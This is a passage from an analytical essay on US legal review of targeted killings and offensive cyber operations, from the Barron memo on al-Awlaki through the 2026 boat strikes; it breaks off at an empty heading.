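Barron had to analyze the CIA's role separately because its officers are not members of the armed forces. He concluded that Congress had no more intended to outlaw a CIA strike than a virtually identical military one, but the government has blacked out much of his argument. He reasoned similarly about a law against conspiring to murder people abroad. Joe Biden, who introduced that law in the Senate in 1995, had told his colleagues that it did not cover authorized government actions.

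That left the Constitution. Barron accepted that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and the Fourth Amendment's limits on seizures probably protected al-Awlaki even in Yemen. Courts decide how much process the government owes someone by weighing that person's interest against the government's. Barron decided that al-Awlaki was owed no further process, at least where four conditions held:

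- his activities posed a "continued and imminent" threat to Americans;
- the highest intelligence officials had reviewed the factual basis for the operation;
- capture was infeasible;
- the CIA and the Pentagon kept checking whether capture had become possible.

Barron's reasoning is much more careful than that of the interrogation memos, and he confronted the hardest questions. But almost every conclusion depends on "the facts represented to us" by the Pentagon, the CIA and the rest of the intelligence community. OLC has no investigators, so its lawyers deferred to their clients on whether al-Awlaki was planning attacks and whether anyone could arrest him. Barron also wrote that the facts before him were sufficient to justify the strike, without deciding whether they were necessary. A later administration with a weaker case could therefore cite his opinion without contradicting it.

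The approval also had no expiry date, and the strike came more than fourteen months later. The ACLU reads the opinion as allowing the agencies to judge, without returning to OLC, whether capture had become feasible.

On September 30, 2011, missiles from one or more drones hit al-Awlaki's vehicle in northern Yemen, killing him, another US citizen named Samir Khan, and at least two other people. Two weeks later, a strike on an open-air café killed at least seven people, including al-Awlaki's teenage son Abdulrahman, also a US citizen. The reported target, an Egyptian, survived. Attorney General Eric Holder later said that the United States had not specifically targeted Khan or Abdulrahman.

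Holder wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy in May 2013 that the decision to target al-Awlaki had undergone an "exceptionally rigorous interagency legal review". He added that the administration had explained its legal justification to the congressional oversight committees well before the strike. If so, a small number of legislators knew the argument in time to object, though they could not veto the operation or discuss it publicly.

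### Two lawsuits and no ruling on the killing

A year before the strike, al-Awlaki's father, Nasser al-Aulaqi, asked a court to bar the government from killing his son unless the son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent" threat that only lethal force could stop. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2010.

Bates's first ground was standing. A relative can sue on someone's behalf as a "next friend" if that person has no access to the courts and the relative is truly dedicated to their interests. Georgetown Law's summary of the decision, *al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), notes that the father met neither requirement. The government had said that the law would bar it from using lethal force against al-Awlaki if he surrendered peacefully, and al-Awlaki had said in a video that he would never surrender.

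The second ground was the political question doctrine. Bates wrote in *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (D.D.C. 2010) that he would have to decide how closely al-Awlaki was tied to AQAP, how closely AQAP was tied to al-Qaeda, whether al-Awlaki posed an imminent threat, and whether the government had other reasonable means of dealing with that threat. He thought judges lacked both the information and a workable standard for answering such questions. The father's lawyers conceded that a court could not review a targeting decision in real time. They proposed that it enforce the order afterwards through contempt proceedings or damages, but Bates held that judges should not second-guess military action in hindsight either.

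The judge called his own conclusion "somewhat unsettling". He asked why the government needed a judge's approval to put a citizen overseas under electronic surveillance but, by its own argument, no judge could review a decision to kill one. He also observed that no court seemed ever to have used the political question doctrine to dismiss a citizen's claim that American action abroad had violated his personal constitutional rights. He considered prisoners' cases different because the Constitution expressly gives judges a role in detention and because those cases concern something the government has already done.

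After the strikes, Nasser al-Aulaqi and Khan's mother sued several officials personally, including Leon Panetta, who had run the CIA and then the Pentagon. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the same district court dismissed this case too, in April 2014, but she rejected Bates's main reason for dismissing the earlier one. She wrote that the government's war powers did not give it "carte blanche" to take a citizen's life without any judicial review, and held that a court could hear the dispute. She also found that the complaint stated a plausible claim that officials had denied al-Awlaki due process. The claims for Khan and Abdulrahman failed because their families alleged, in substance, only that officials had been careless.

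Al-Awlaki's claim then failed for lack of a remedy. Congress has never passed a statute allowing people to sue federal officials for damages over constitutional violations like this one. The Supreme Court had permitted some such suits without a statute, starting with Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents (1971), but had extended that precedent only twice in more than forty years. Collyer declined to extend it to war, writing that the officials "must be trusted and expected to act in accordance with the U.S. Constitution".

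She reached that point with little help from the government, which had refused her order to hand over classified declarations it had given Bates. She called its opposition "truculent" and wrote that she would have let the case continue if she had not pieced together enough facts from public records. The officials also conceded that disputed details in Holder's letter were not properly before her. So no court has tested the claim that the legal review was exceptionally rigorous.

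The two judges disagreed about whether courts have any role, but neither decided whether the killing was lawful. The most authoritative answer is still the opinion by Barron, who worked for the government that carried out the strike.

### How the opinion became public

While these cases failed, lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act eventually succeeded. Two New York Times reporters, Charlie Savage and Scott Shane, requested OLC's opinions on targeted killing under the Act in 2010, and the ACLU made its own requests in 2011. At first OLC would not confirm that it had any opinion about killing a citizen. A trial judge ruled for the government in January 2013.

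Officials then undermined the government's case for secrecy. In February 2013 someone leaked a 16-page Justice Department white paper on killing a US citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader, and the department officially released it within days. Brennan told a Senate committee that month that OLC's advice "establishes the legal boundaries within which we can operate". Holder, Koh and the Pentagon's general counsel had already given speeches defending such strikes as lawful.

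In *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the government had lost the right to withhold its legal analysis. The court agreed that officials had properly classified the opinion. But the white paper followed nearly the same reasoning, and the government could not rely on OLC's advice in public and then keep that advice secret. The court released only the legal parts, with some deletions, and withheld the opening part, which set out the intelligence on al-Awlaki and how the agencies would carry out the operation. Readers can therefore check Barron's legal reasoning but not the facts on which he based his conclusions.

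The government faced pressure from the Senate as well as the court order. The First Amendment Coalition points out that senators had threatened to block Barron's appointment as a federal judge over access to the memo. They could connect him to the memo because he had signed it.

The Second Circuit rejected the government's warning that disclosure would discourage agencies from asking OLC for advice. The judges wrote that the argument "proves too much", since it would mean nobody could ever waive the secrecy of legal advice. They considered agencies sophisticated enough to know the risk and added, "We need not fear that OLC will lack for clients." But the ruling gives some support to Hathaway's inference that agencies became warier of formal opinions. The court's decision depended on how much officials had said in public, so a cautious official could conclude that it was safest to say less,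 or to put less in writing.

### Legal tests and policy tests in the standing rules

Barron's opinion dealt with a single target, but on May 22, 2013, President Obama signed general rules, the Presidential Policy Guidance. The next day, he gave a speech in which he acknowledged authorizing the strike on al-Awlaki. The rules covered lethal strikes and captures outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", which in practice meant recognized war zones such as Afghanistan. The administration published a redacted text in August 2016, after the ACLU sued for it.

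Under the 2013 guidance, an agency that wanted to kill a particular person submitted a nomination. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from across the government, prepared a profile of that person. The agency's general counsel reviewed whether the proposal was legal and sent the conclusions to the NSC legal adviser, who consulted lawyers from other departments. An interagency counterterrorism group considered the nomination, followed by the departments' deputy heads. If the department heads agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve it. The president had to decide only if they disagreed or if the target was a US person (a citizen or someone else with certain strong legal ties to the country).

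President Biden's version, the October 2022 *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, moved that decision up to the president, who made it at both stages of a two-stage process. The military or the CIA first proposed a plan for a whole country. The plan had to state its basis in domestic and international law, the terrorist groups the agency wanted to target, the weapons or other assets it might use, and any exceptions the agency wanted. The agency's general counsel reviewed the plan and referred the legal conclusions to the NSC legal adviser, who consulted lawyers from Justice, State, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These are largely the offices that make up the Lawyers Group. The deputies and the principals considered the plan before it went to the president.

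The agency then proposed individual targets, and each name went through a similar legal review. In parallel, the National Counterterrorism Center assessed the person, and an interagency counterterrorism group examined the case for a strike. The deputies had to consider whether killing the person would materially reduce the threat from the person's group and how it would affect wider American interests in the region. The National Security Advisor and two other senior White House officials could then send the name to the principals or directly to the president. The president's approval normally lasted until the next annual review.

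Once a name was on the list, the agency could strike without going back to the interagency lawyers, provided it followed the country plan and met these conditions:

- the agency assessed that capture was not feasible;
- it had near certainty that it had identified an approved target who belonged to a listed group;
- it had near certainty that the operation would not injure or kill non-combatants.

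Some of these tests are law and others are policy, and the difference determines who can waive them. The memorandum required a legal basis for using force, such as the 2001 authorization, and a basis in international law for acting on another country's territory, normally that government's consent. The target had to be someone the military may attack under the law of armed conflict. Under the memorandum, a president could not waive these requirements, because every exception still had to comply fully with domestic and international law.

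The near-certainty rules were policy. The law of armed conflict allows an attack that is expected to kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Requiring near certainty that no civilian will die is much stricter, and a president can relax that requirement without changing any law. The requirement that a target pose a "continuing imminent threat" to US persons was also policy in most cases. It is harder to classify when the target is a US citizen, because Barron had concluded that killing al-Awlaki was constitutional partly on the grounds that he posed an imminent threat and could not feasibly be captured. A president who dropped those conditions for everyone could therefore lose part of the legal argument for killing Americans.

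The White House allowed exceptions, which it called variances. An agency needed one to attack anybody who was not on the approved list or to strike without meeting the usual criteria. Only the president could grant a variance, either in advance as part of a country plan or case by case. A proposal to kill a US person always required a variance and a separate legal analysis from the Justice Department. That analysis was also required if officials could reasonably foresee that a strike on somebody else would kill or injure an identified US person. This provision might cover a case like that of Samir Khan, who died in al-Awlaki's car, if officials had known he was there.

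The rules allowed for emergencies. An agency head could ask the president for an expedited decision, and in urgent cases the review of a target could go ahead without the lawyers at State, the Pentagon, the CIA and the intelligence director's office. The policy also did not stop an agency from acting in lawful self-defense when Americans or their allies faced an imminent attack.

After an operation, the agency had to notify the White House at once, send a preliminary report within 48 hours and send a formal one within seven days. The reports covered who had died and any possible civilian casualties. The agency also had to promptly notify congressional leaders and the senior members of its main oversight committees. The published text does not require the lawyers who had approved the target to see these reports or reconsider their advice in light of them.

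### The changes under Trump, and the rules now

President Trump replaced the 2013 guidance in October 2017 with the Principles, Standards, and Procedures, which the government released in redacted form in 2021. The president approved a plan for each country, and the military or the CIA then chose individual targets without interagency review of each one. A target no longer had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The general standard was still near certainty that no civilians would die, but the New York Times reported that some country plans applied it only to women and children and accepted a lower standard for adult men.

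Biden suspended this arrangement when he took office and required White House approval for strikes outside war zones while his staff wrote the 2022 memorandum. The memorandum kept Trump's country plans and restored the review of individual names.

Soon after Trump returned to office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the constraints on airstrikes and commando raids and gave commanders more freedom to choose targets, CBS News reported in February 2025. The New York Times reported that Trump had rescinded Biden's 2022 memorandum and returned to something close to the 2017 system. The administration has not published the new rules. Even if they kept the interagency steps on paper, most of the NSC staff who ran those steps are gone. The strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025, have a different legal basis.

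Presidents issued four sets of rules in twelve years, which shows how little a policy test binds the next president. None of the changes needed a vote in Congress or a new OLC opinion. The underlying legal tests did not change, but for foreign targets they are looser than the policy rules, and much of the protection for civilians was in the policy that each new president rewrote.

### Strikes and civilian deaths

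Nobody can tell from the official figures whether the 2013 rules worked. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The report did not break these totals down by year, so the periods before and after May 2013 cannot be compared. A separate report for 2016 listed 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. That rate is much lower than the earlier average of one non-combatant death for every four to seven strikes, but it covers a single year, and Trump ended the annual public reports in 2019.

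Independent counts are higher. The director's report acknowledged that outside organizations put non-combatant deaths for 2009 to 2015 at between 200 and slightly over 900. Those groups relied on local news reports, witnesses and leaks, which can exaggerate the number of civilians or miss deaths. The government had classified intelligence about who the dead were, but it also had an interest in finding that they were combatants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later cleared him. The director's office denied in 2016 that it counted this way.

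The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, did publish annual figures. They show a steep fall in Pakistan, but much of it came before the new rules:

| Year | US drone strikes in Pakistan | Civilians reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 128 | 89–197 |
| 2011 | 75 | 52–152 |
| 2012 | 50 | 13–63 |
| 2013 | 27 | 0–4 |
| 2014 | 25 | 0–2 |

Over the same period, relations with Pakistan also deteriorated after the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, American troops began leaving Afghanistan, and years of strikes had killed many of al-Qaeda's leaders. The CIA may also have tightened its practice before Obama signed the guidance, in which case the guidance partly recorded a change already under way.

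The presidential rules did not apply in full to Pakistan. In January 2015 a CIA strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whose presence the agency had not detected. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Obama had secretly exempted Pakistan from the requirement that targets pose an imminent threat to the United States. The rules did apply in Yemen, where a strike in December 2013 hit a wedding procession and killed about a dozen people. Human Rights Watch concluded that some and possibly all of them were civilians.

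Presidents could also exempt a place from the rules by reclassifying it. In 2016 the administration treated part of Libya as an area of active hostilities, so nearly 500 strikes on the Islamic State in the city of Sirte do not appear in that year's official count. Trump did the same for parts of Somalia in March 2017, months before he replaced the guidance. The military reported 35 strikes in Somalia that year and 63 in 2019. After the 2025 change, strikes there rose from about ten in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025. The timing suggests that looser rules make strikes easier, but in both periods the president also wanted a more aggressive campaign, and loosening the rules was one way to get it.

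The numbers show at most that strict rules coincided with fewer civilian deaths. They are even weaker evidence of the lawyers' effect, because the near-certainty test was a policy decision and no public figures show how many proposed targets failed legal review.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport during the evacuation of Afghanistan. Commanders expected another attack. Three days later, drone operators followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours because they believed its driver was working with the local branch of the Islamic State and loading explosives. They fired a missile when the car pulled into a courtyard.

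The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called it a "righteous strike". Journalists later showed that the containers Ahmadi had loaded were probably full of water. The Pentagon admitted its mistake on September 17, a week after the New York Times published an investigation that identified Ahmadi.

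The strike did not go through the procedure for named targets, and no interagency group had time to check who the driver was, because the military carried it out in self-defense against what it took to be an imminent attack. The memorandum written the following year, in 2022, would not have required the procedure either, since it kept the same exception.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated the strike and reported in November that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. The law judges commanders by what they reasonably believed at the time, and Said found that they had honestly believed they were stopping a bomb. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Once the operators had decided the car was a threat, they interpreted each ordinary stop as further evidence. He also found that the people watching the video had missed a child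 who was visible in the area two minutes before the launch.

Slower review would have given more people a chance to notice the error, but they might still have missed it. Barron wrote his opinion over months, and he too took the facts from the agencies that wanted to act. A lawyer in Kabul who was wrongly told that the driver was about to bomb the airport could have given correct legal advice based on that claim, and the family would still have died.

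Said recommended that strike teams guard against this by having someone challenge the prevailing interpretation before they fire. Hathaway's proposal for the Lawyers Group is similar, except that her dissenter would argue about the law. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

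## Offensive cyber operations: from White House approval to delegated authority

An offensive cyber operation disrupts, manipulates or destroys somebody else's computers, networks or data. Presidents have changed who approves these operations, much as they changed the rules for drone strikes. Under President Obama, the most serious operations needed the president's approval, after several agencies had given their views. President Trump let the Defense Department approve more operations itself, which reduced other departments' influence. The government has never published the memorandum behind the change.

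### The 2012 directive

In October 2012 President Obama signed the *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (Presidential Policy Directive 20). It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, significant property damage, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to American foreign policy or the economy. The rule covered cyber espionage as well as sabotage. Operations likely to disrupt or damage systems inside the United States also needed the president's approval, except in some emergencies.

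The head of the agency planning the operation judged whether significant consequences were likely. Presidential review therefore depended on a forecast by an official who wanted to act, just as Barron's opinion on al-Awlaki depended on facts from the CIA and the Pentagon.

Other agencies had several chances to object. Planners were to coordinate with the State Department and the CIA's station chief in any country where they expected an operation to have effects, and with Justice, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as appropriate. An interagency working group took up policy disputes, which could go up to the deputies and then the principals. These officials had to consider the risk of retaliation, the stability of the internet, who owned the affected networks, and whether the operation would set a precedent the United States would not want other countries to follow. They also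 had to explain their decisions in terms broad enough to guide later proposals.

The arrangements for legal review were looser. The NSC staff led interagency reviews of legal issues "as needed" and referred questions to the agencies' chief lawyers, or to the Justice Department if the agencies disagreed.

The directive also required the government to seek consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects, unless the operation was part of a military action the president had approved or was an act of self-defense. The president could make other exceptions on the advice of the deputies. In an emergency, the defense secretary could respond to an imminent attack without waiting for the president's approval, if the response was nonlethal and unlikely to have significant consequences.

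The government meant to keep the directive classified until 2037. In 2012 the Washington Post revealed that it existed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, immediately requested a copy, but the National Security Agency refused and the White House released only a summary, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Unclassified Summary of Presidential Cybersecurity Directive* (2013). In June 2013 the Guardian published the top-secret text, which Estep (2013) quoted in *An Aggressive New Cybersecurity Strategy*. The leaked directive limited the government's public position to a single sentence until the deputies approved a communications strategy. That sentence stated that all the government's activities in cyberspace were consistent with a strategy published in 2011.

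### The 2018 memorandum and its revision

Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and an administration official confirmed it in CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is still classified, and outsiders know only what officials have chosen to say about it.

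The best-known description comes from Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel and later the NSC legal adviser whom the White House dismissed in 2025. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Ney (2020) said that the memorandum allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for "time-sensitive" operations. In *The Pentagon’s General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, University of Texas law professor Robert Chesney (2020) compared this with earlier official statements and explained that the delegation was already known to cover actions that fall short of a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. "Time-sensitive" might narrow the delegation further, but outsiders do not know how strictly the memorandum defines the term.

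Both documents appear to reserve approval of the deadliest and most destructive operations for the president. They may differ most on operations that hurt nobody but cause a diplomatic crisis. The 2012 directive required presidential approval for these, while public descriptions of the 2018 threshold do not mention foreign policy.

The State Department's main complaint concerned operations in third countries. The military might want to disable a Russian server in a country whose government knows nothing about it, and State wanted more say in whether to warn that government. According to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* (2022), the Pentagon had grown used to running operations with little consultation beyond a "pro forma briefing" at the outset. Sean Plankey, who had worked on cyber policy in Trump's White House, replied that the memorandum contained checks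 and balances and did not let the Pentagon act unilaterally.

President Biden's staff began a review in early 2022, and by May the departments had reportedly agreed to give State a greater role in decisions about notifying third countries. State then pushed for more but largely failed to get it. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported in November that the Defense Department had kept the key parts of its powers. The revised text, then awaiting Biden's review, would give the White House details of planned operations well in advance and let agencies challenge an operation through a "documented dispute resolution process". A written record of objections would improve on the Lawyers Group's non-papers, which left out whatever its members disagreed about. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine the policy as part of its new cyber strategy, according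 to a Nextgov/FCW report excerpted in Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

### What the Pentagon's lawyers check

Delegation left more of the legal review to the Defense Department's own lawyers. Ney's speech describes their work in unusual detail. They first ask the planners about the military objective, the location of the target, how the operators will get in, what will happen to the system, and whether civilians or public services depend on it. They then turn to American law.

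- **Authority to act.** The lawyers look for a source of power. It may be the president's constitutional authority to use the military for important national interests, provided the operation falls short of war. It may also be a statute, such as the 2001 authorization for the use of force or a 2018 law on responding to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. They also check that the plan complies with the president's specific orders and the 2018 memorandum.
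- **Criminal law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits breaking into computers or damaging them. It exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention the military. Ney argued that Congress wrote it to stop thieves and hackers, not to restrict military operations abroad. Barron had read the law on murdering Americans overseas in much the same way. Chesney thinks Ney is right and blames poor drafting.
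- **Free speech.** Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information from abroad, and an operation against foreign propaganda could interfere with it. The lawyers consider whether the operation is aimed at covert foreign actors rather than at what they say, and how closely the target is tied to a foreign government.
- **Privacy.** An operation against a foreign network may also pick up Americans' messages.

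Caroline Krass, who wrote the 2011 opinion on Libya, was the Pentagon's general counsel by 2023. She explained the privacy test in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*. Operations against foreigners overseas generally need no warrant, but the Fourth Amendment still requires any search that affects Americans' rights to be reasonable. The lawyers therefore ask whether the collection is focused enough and whether there are limits on how long the government keeps the messages and who can see them.

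International law is less settled. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in cases such as self-defense. To decide whether a cyber operation amounts to force, the lawyers ask whether its physical effects would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused them. Chesney noticed that Ney did not rule out that other operations could also count as force, such as corrupting a country's financial data.

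An operation that falls short of force may still be a prohibited intervention if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Tampering with an election is the standard example. Krass acknowledged that lawyers have not settled what counts as coercion, or whether an attempt has to succeed. She pointed out that requiring success would make it harder for a country with good cyber defenses to accuse an attacker of breaking the law, because the attack would have failed.

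A state injured by another state's unlawful act may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal step meant to make the offender stop. It must be proportionate and directed at the responsible state, and must usually be preceded by a demand to stop. Ney said that officials commonly cannot establish in time who was behind an attack or whether it broke international law. In those cases countermeasures are unavailable, so the lawyers need a different legal basis for the response.

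Ney's position on sovereignty makes such a basis much easier to find. He argued that there is no general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory that involve neither force nor coercion, because too few states have consistently treated them as unlawful. He compared these operations to espionage, which the United States does not regard as a violation of international law in itself. The department had already applied this view in its reviews.

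In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, had been more open than Ney to the possibility that an operation could violate sovereignty. Chesney points out that Egan's speech came out of an interagency assessment, while Ney's presumably gave only the Pentagon's view. The 2012 directive had also made foreign consent the default, whatever the law required. Without such a rule, the Pentagon's reading of sovereignty matters much more, because it may be a planner's only basis for deciding whether to seek the other country's consent. Ney at least published the reading, so allies and scholars can dispute it.

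Finally, the lawyers apply the principles of the law of armed conflict. An operation must serve a military purpose, distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and avoid excessive civilian harm. Department policy is to follow these principles even outside armed conflict, where the law may not require them, but a later secretary could narrow that policy.

Most of this work falls to judge advocates and civilian lawyers close to the operations. Krass told them their role was especially vital because courts often will not rule on such matters. Neither she nor Ney gave an example of an operation the lawyers had stopped.

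### What Congress added by statute

Congress helped shift authority toward the Pentagon. For years, agencies had argued over whether a secret military cyber operation was a covert action, which would require a written finding by the president and notice to the intelligence committees. In 2018, members of Congress negotiating the annual defense bill complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations" on the question. The resulting law treats secret and deniable military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the rules on covert action. The president or the defense secretary must authorize these operations.

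Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, shows that Congress built a separate set of notices at around the same time. As the law stood in July 2020, the Defense Department had to tell the House and Senate Armed Services Committees about the following:

| Provision | What the committees learn | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 395 | Sensitive military cyber operations, meaning those intended to have effects abroad in places where US forces are not involved in hostilities | Written notice within 48 hours |
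| 10 U.S.C. § 396 | Results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities as weapons | Every quarter |
| 10 U.S.C. § 396 | Use of a capability that has undergone such a review | Within 48 hours |
| 10 U.S.C. § 484 | All offensive and significant military cyber operations, with the legal authorities and limits that applied | Quarterly briefing |
| Section 1642 of the defense act for 2020 | Any cyber authority the president delegates to the secretary, and the operational plans the secretary approves under it | Within 15 days |

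The notices about legal reviews build on the Pentagon's wider practice of reviewing new weapons before it uses them.

Chesney uses this record to argue that Congress and the executive branch have been working partners on cyber operations, contrary to the common view that Congress has given up its role in war. Congress confirmed that the military could act, removed a legal obstacle, and demanded regular information in return. Officials have a reason to plan an operation more carefully if they know that somebody outside their department will learn about it, and Congress can change the law if it dislikes what it hears. The quarterly briefing must also cover legal issues, so legislators regularly hear something about the lawyers' reasoning.

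Chesney acknowledges that approval by the defense secretary does not put the president's own reputation at stake as a signed finding does, and that the law does not require the secretary to put the approval in writing. He also says that learning how well the notices work would require interviewing the people involved. In 2020 no American statute specifically prohibited any kind of military cyber operation, not even planting malware in a foreign power grid.

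The War Powers Resolution does little to limit offensive cyber operations. The executive branch decides whether an operation counts as "hostilities" largely by asking whether it exposes American troops to danger, the argument Koh made about Libya. Hackers at a base in Maryland face no such danger, so the sixty-day clock would almost never start. Chesney warns that this reasoning looks increasingly dated as technology lets the United States coerce other countries without risking its own forces.

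Congress entered this partnership mainly to help the military act. The Armed Services Committees receive the 48-hour notices, and their leading members helped write the law that exempted these operations from the covert-action rules. The notices arrive after an operation, so they may discourage a reckless one, but they give legislators no chance to object beforehand.

### Speed and its costs

Supporters of delegation say the old process hardly worked. John Bolton, who became National Security Advisor in 2018, wrote in his memoir that he found it "frozen solid". The 2018 negotiators in Congress said that outside war zones the Pentagon could propose only operations it was willing to conduct openly, on computers that others could trace back to the United States. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's top lawyer until 2019, told CyberScoop that requiring the NSC to decide case by case would undermine the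 purpose of delegating authority. James Lewis, a cyber policy expert at a Washington think tank, blamed State for taking too long to agree. In a statement published by WisPolitics, Representative Mike Gallagher urged Biden to leave the 2018 memorandum unchanged for the sake of "speed and agility".

Bolton's account also suggests that the Pentagon contributed to the delay, along with the old procedure. He wrote that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, even the White House, and that its all-or-nothing approach to the negotiations had infuriated the other agencies.

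Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, thought more agencies and more senior officials should review operations that carried greater diplomatic risk, could do more damage or were more likely to set a precedent for other countries. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said allies worried that an American operation on their networks could draw them into a dispute with an adversary. Jason Healey, who had worked on cyber defense in President George W. Bush's White House, warned that an operation might hit the wrong target, spread out of control, or take place during a diplomatic negotiation its planners did not know about.

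Healey's last example is particularly hard for a Pentagon lawyer to catch, because the operation could be lawful and the lawyer might have no way of knowing about the talks. An interagency meeting is useful partly because somebody from the State Department may know about them.

Public evidence suggests that the military became more active. Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online, around the 2018 midterm elections, reportedly under the new memorandum. AFCEA reported that General Paul Nakasone, who led the command, said in 2023 that its lawyers were already very busy with mission plans in 2020, though the pace then was "nothing like the pace of 2023". Between 2018 and late 2022, the command also sent teams to 21 countries on 38 missions to search for malware and other weaknesses, according to The Record's *Biden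 signs $858 billion defense policy bill into law*. Those missions were defensive, so they provide little evidence about how attacks were approved.

It is harder to tell whether the operations made the country safer. A person briefed on the discussions told CyberScoop that Cyber Command had "a bunch of good wins" against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but this anonymous account gave few details and circulated while the Pentagon was fighting to keep its powers. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the command disrupted Iranian systems while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes. Chesney considers the operation de-escalatory. However, it supports cyber operations more than delegation, since a White House considering missile strikes was presumably involved in the decision. The critics described dangers but did not point to a delegated operation that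 had caused an escalation.

### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

On August 12, 2026, Trump extended part of this work to private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a program in which vetted American companies, under federal control, can break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. Chertoff (2026) notes in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the program raises novel questions for the companies that join.

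The program belongs to law enforcement and has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. They must review every proposed operation, coordinate with each other, and give the company written approval before it acts. The memorandum describes the operations as part of the "investigatory, protective, or intelligence" work of federal law enforcement, which closely follows the wording of the exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On paper, this gives the program a clearer defense under the Act than the military has. However, the exemption covers the activity of government agencies, which may be why the memorandum states so often that companies act only under federal control.

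The two directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This list is shorter than the one in the 2012 directive. An operation that damaged property or angered an ally, but was not a use of force, could apparently go ahead without approval from the president or a cabinet member.

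The memorandum also makes it easier to treat a target as an ordinary criminal group. Officials are to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is part of one or works entirely under its direction. Ney had said that the military often cannot tell in time who is behind an attack. If officials wrongly assume that a group is independent, they could approve an attack on a foreign intelligence service as a police operation.

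Legal review falls mainly to the Justice Department. If an operation is directed at an American or raises questions under the Constitution, federal law or international law, the department's lawyers must help ensure that it has any authorization it needs, from a judge or otherwise. A judge may therefore see some operations beforehand, which almost never happens with military ones. But the Justice Department also helps run the program, so its lawyers will review plans their own department wants to carry out. State, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies take part in "deconfliction", which is meant to keep operations from interfering with one another. A classified annex governs the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether State can block an operation.

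Companies can propose operations, so some proposals will come from contractors with a financial interest in approval. Companies may also sign commercial agreements with other businesses that supply information about threats. The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that accidentally targets an American or a computer in the United States must stop and report it immediately. The memorandum also calls for automation to streamline the program where appropriate, but the directors must still review each operation.

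Much depends on operating procedures that the directors had to write by October 11, 2026. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said soon after the signing that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break" the effort. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at the companies able to work at scale to be reluctant to accept poorly defined legal and operational risks.

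Written approval at least makes a named official responsible for each operation, which the Lawyers Group's advice did not. But fewer people outside the executive branch may learn of these operations, because the notices Chesney describes cover military operations, not those run by Justice and Homeland Security. The directors must send their first report on the program to two White House officials in February 2027, and the published text does not require them to send it to Congress.

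## The boat strikes since 2025: review when lawyers are overruled

On September 2, 2025, the US military attacked a small boat in the Caribbean and killed all 11 people on board. The Trump administration said they were smuggling drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Similar strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) described the attack of November 30, 2026, as the 73rd the government had disclosed. Another followed on December 5, and CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total death toll at at least 248, though the UPI news agency had reported 249 a week earlier. The administration has published little evidence that the dead were traffickers.

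The campaign went through internal legal review. Lawyers from several agencies met to discuss it, and OLC wrote an opinion of more than forty pages. It is much less clear that any of those lawyers could have stopped it.

### The order of events

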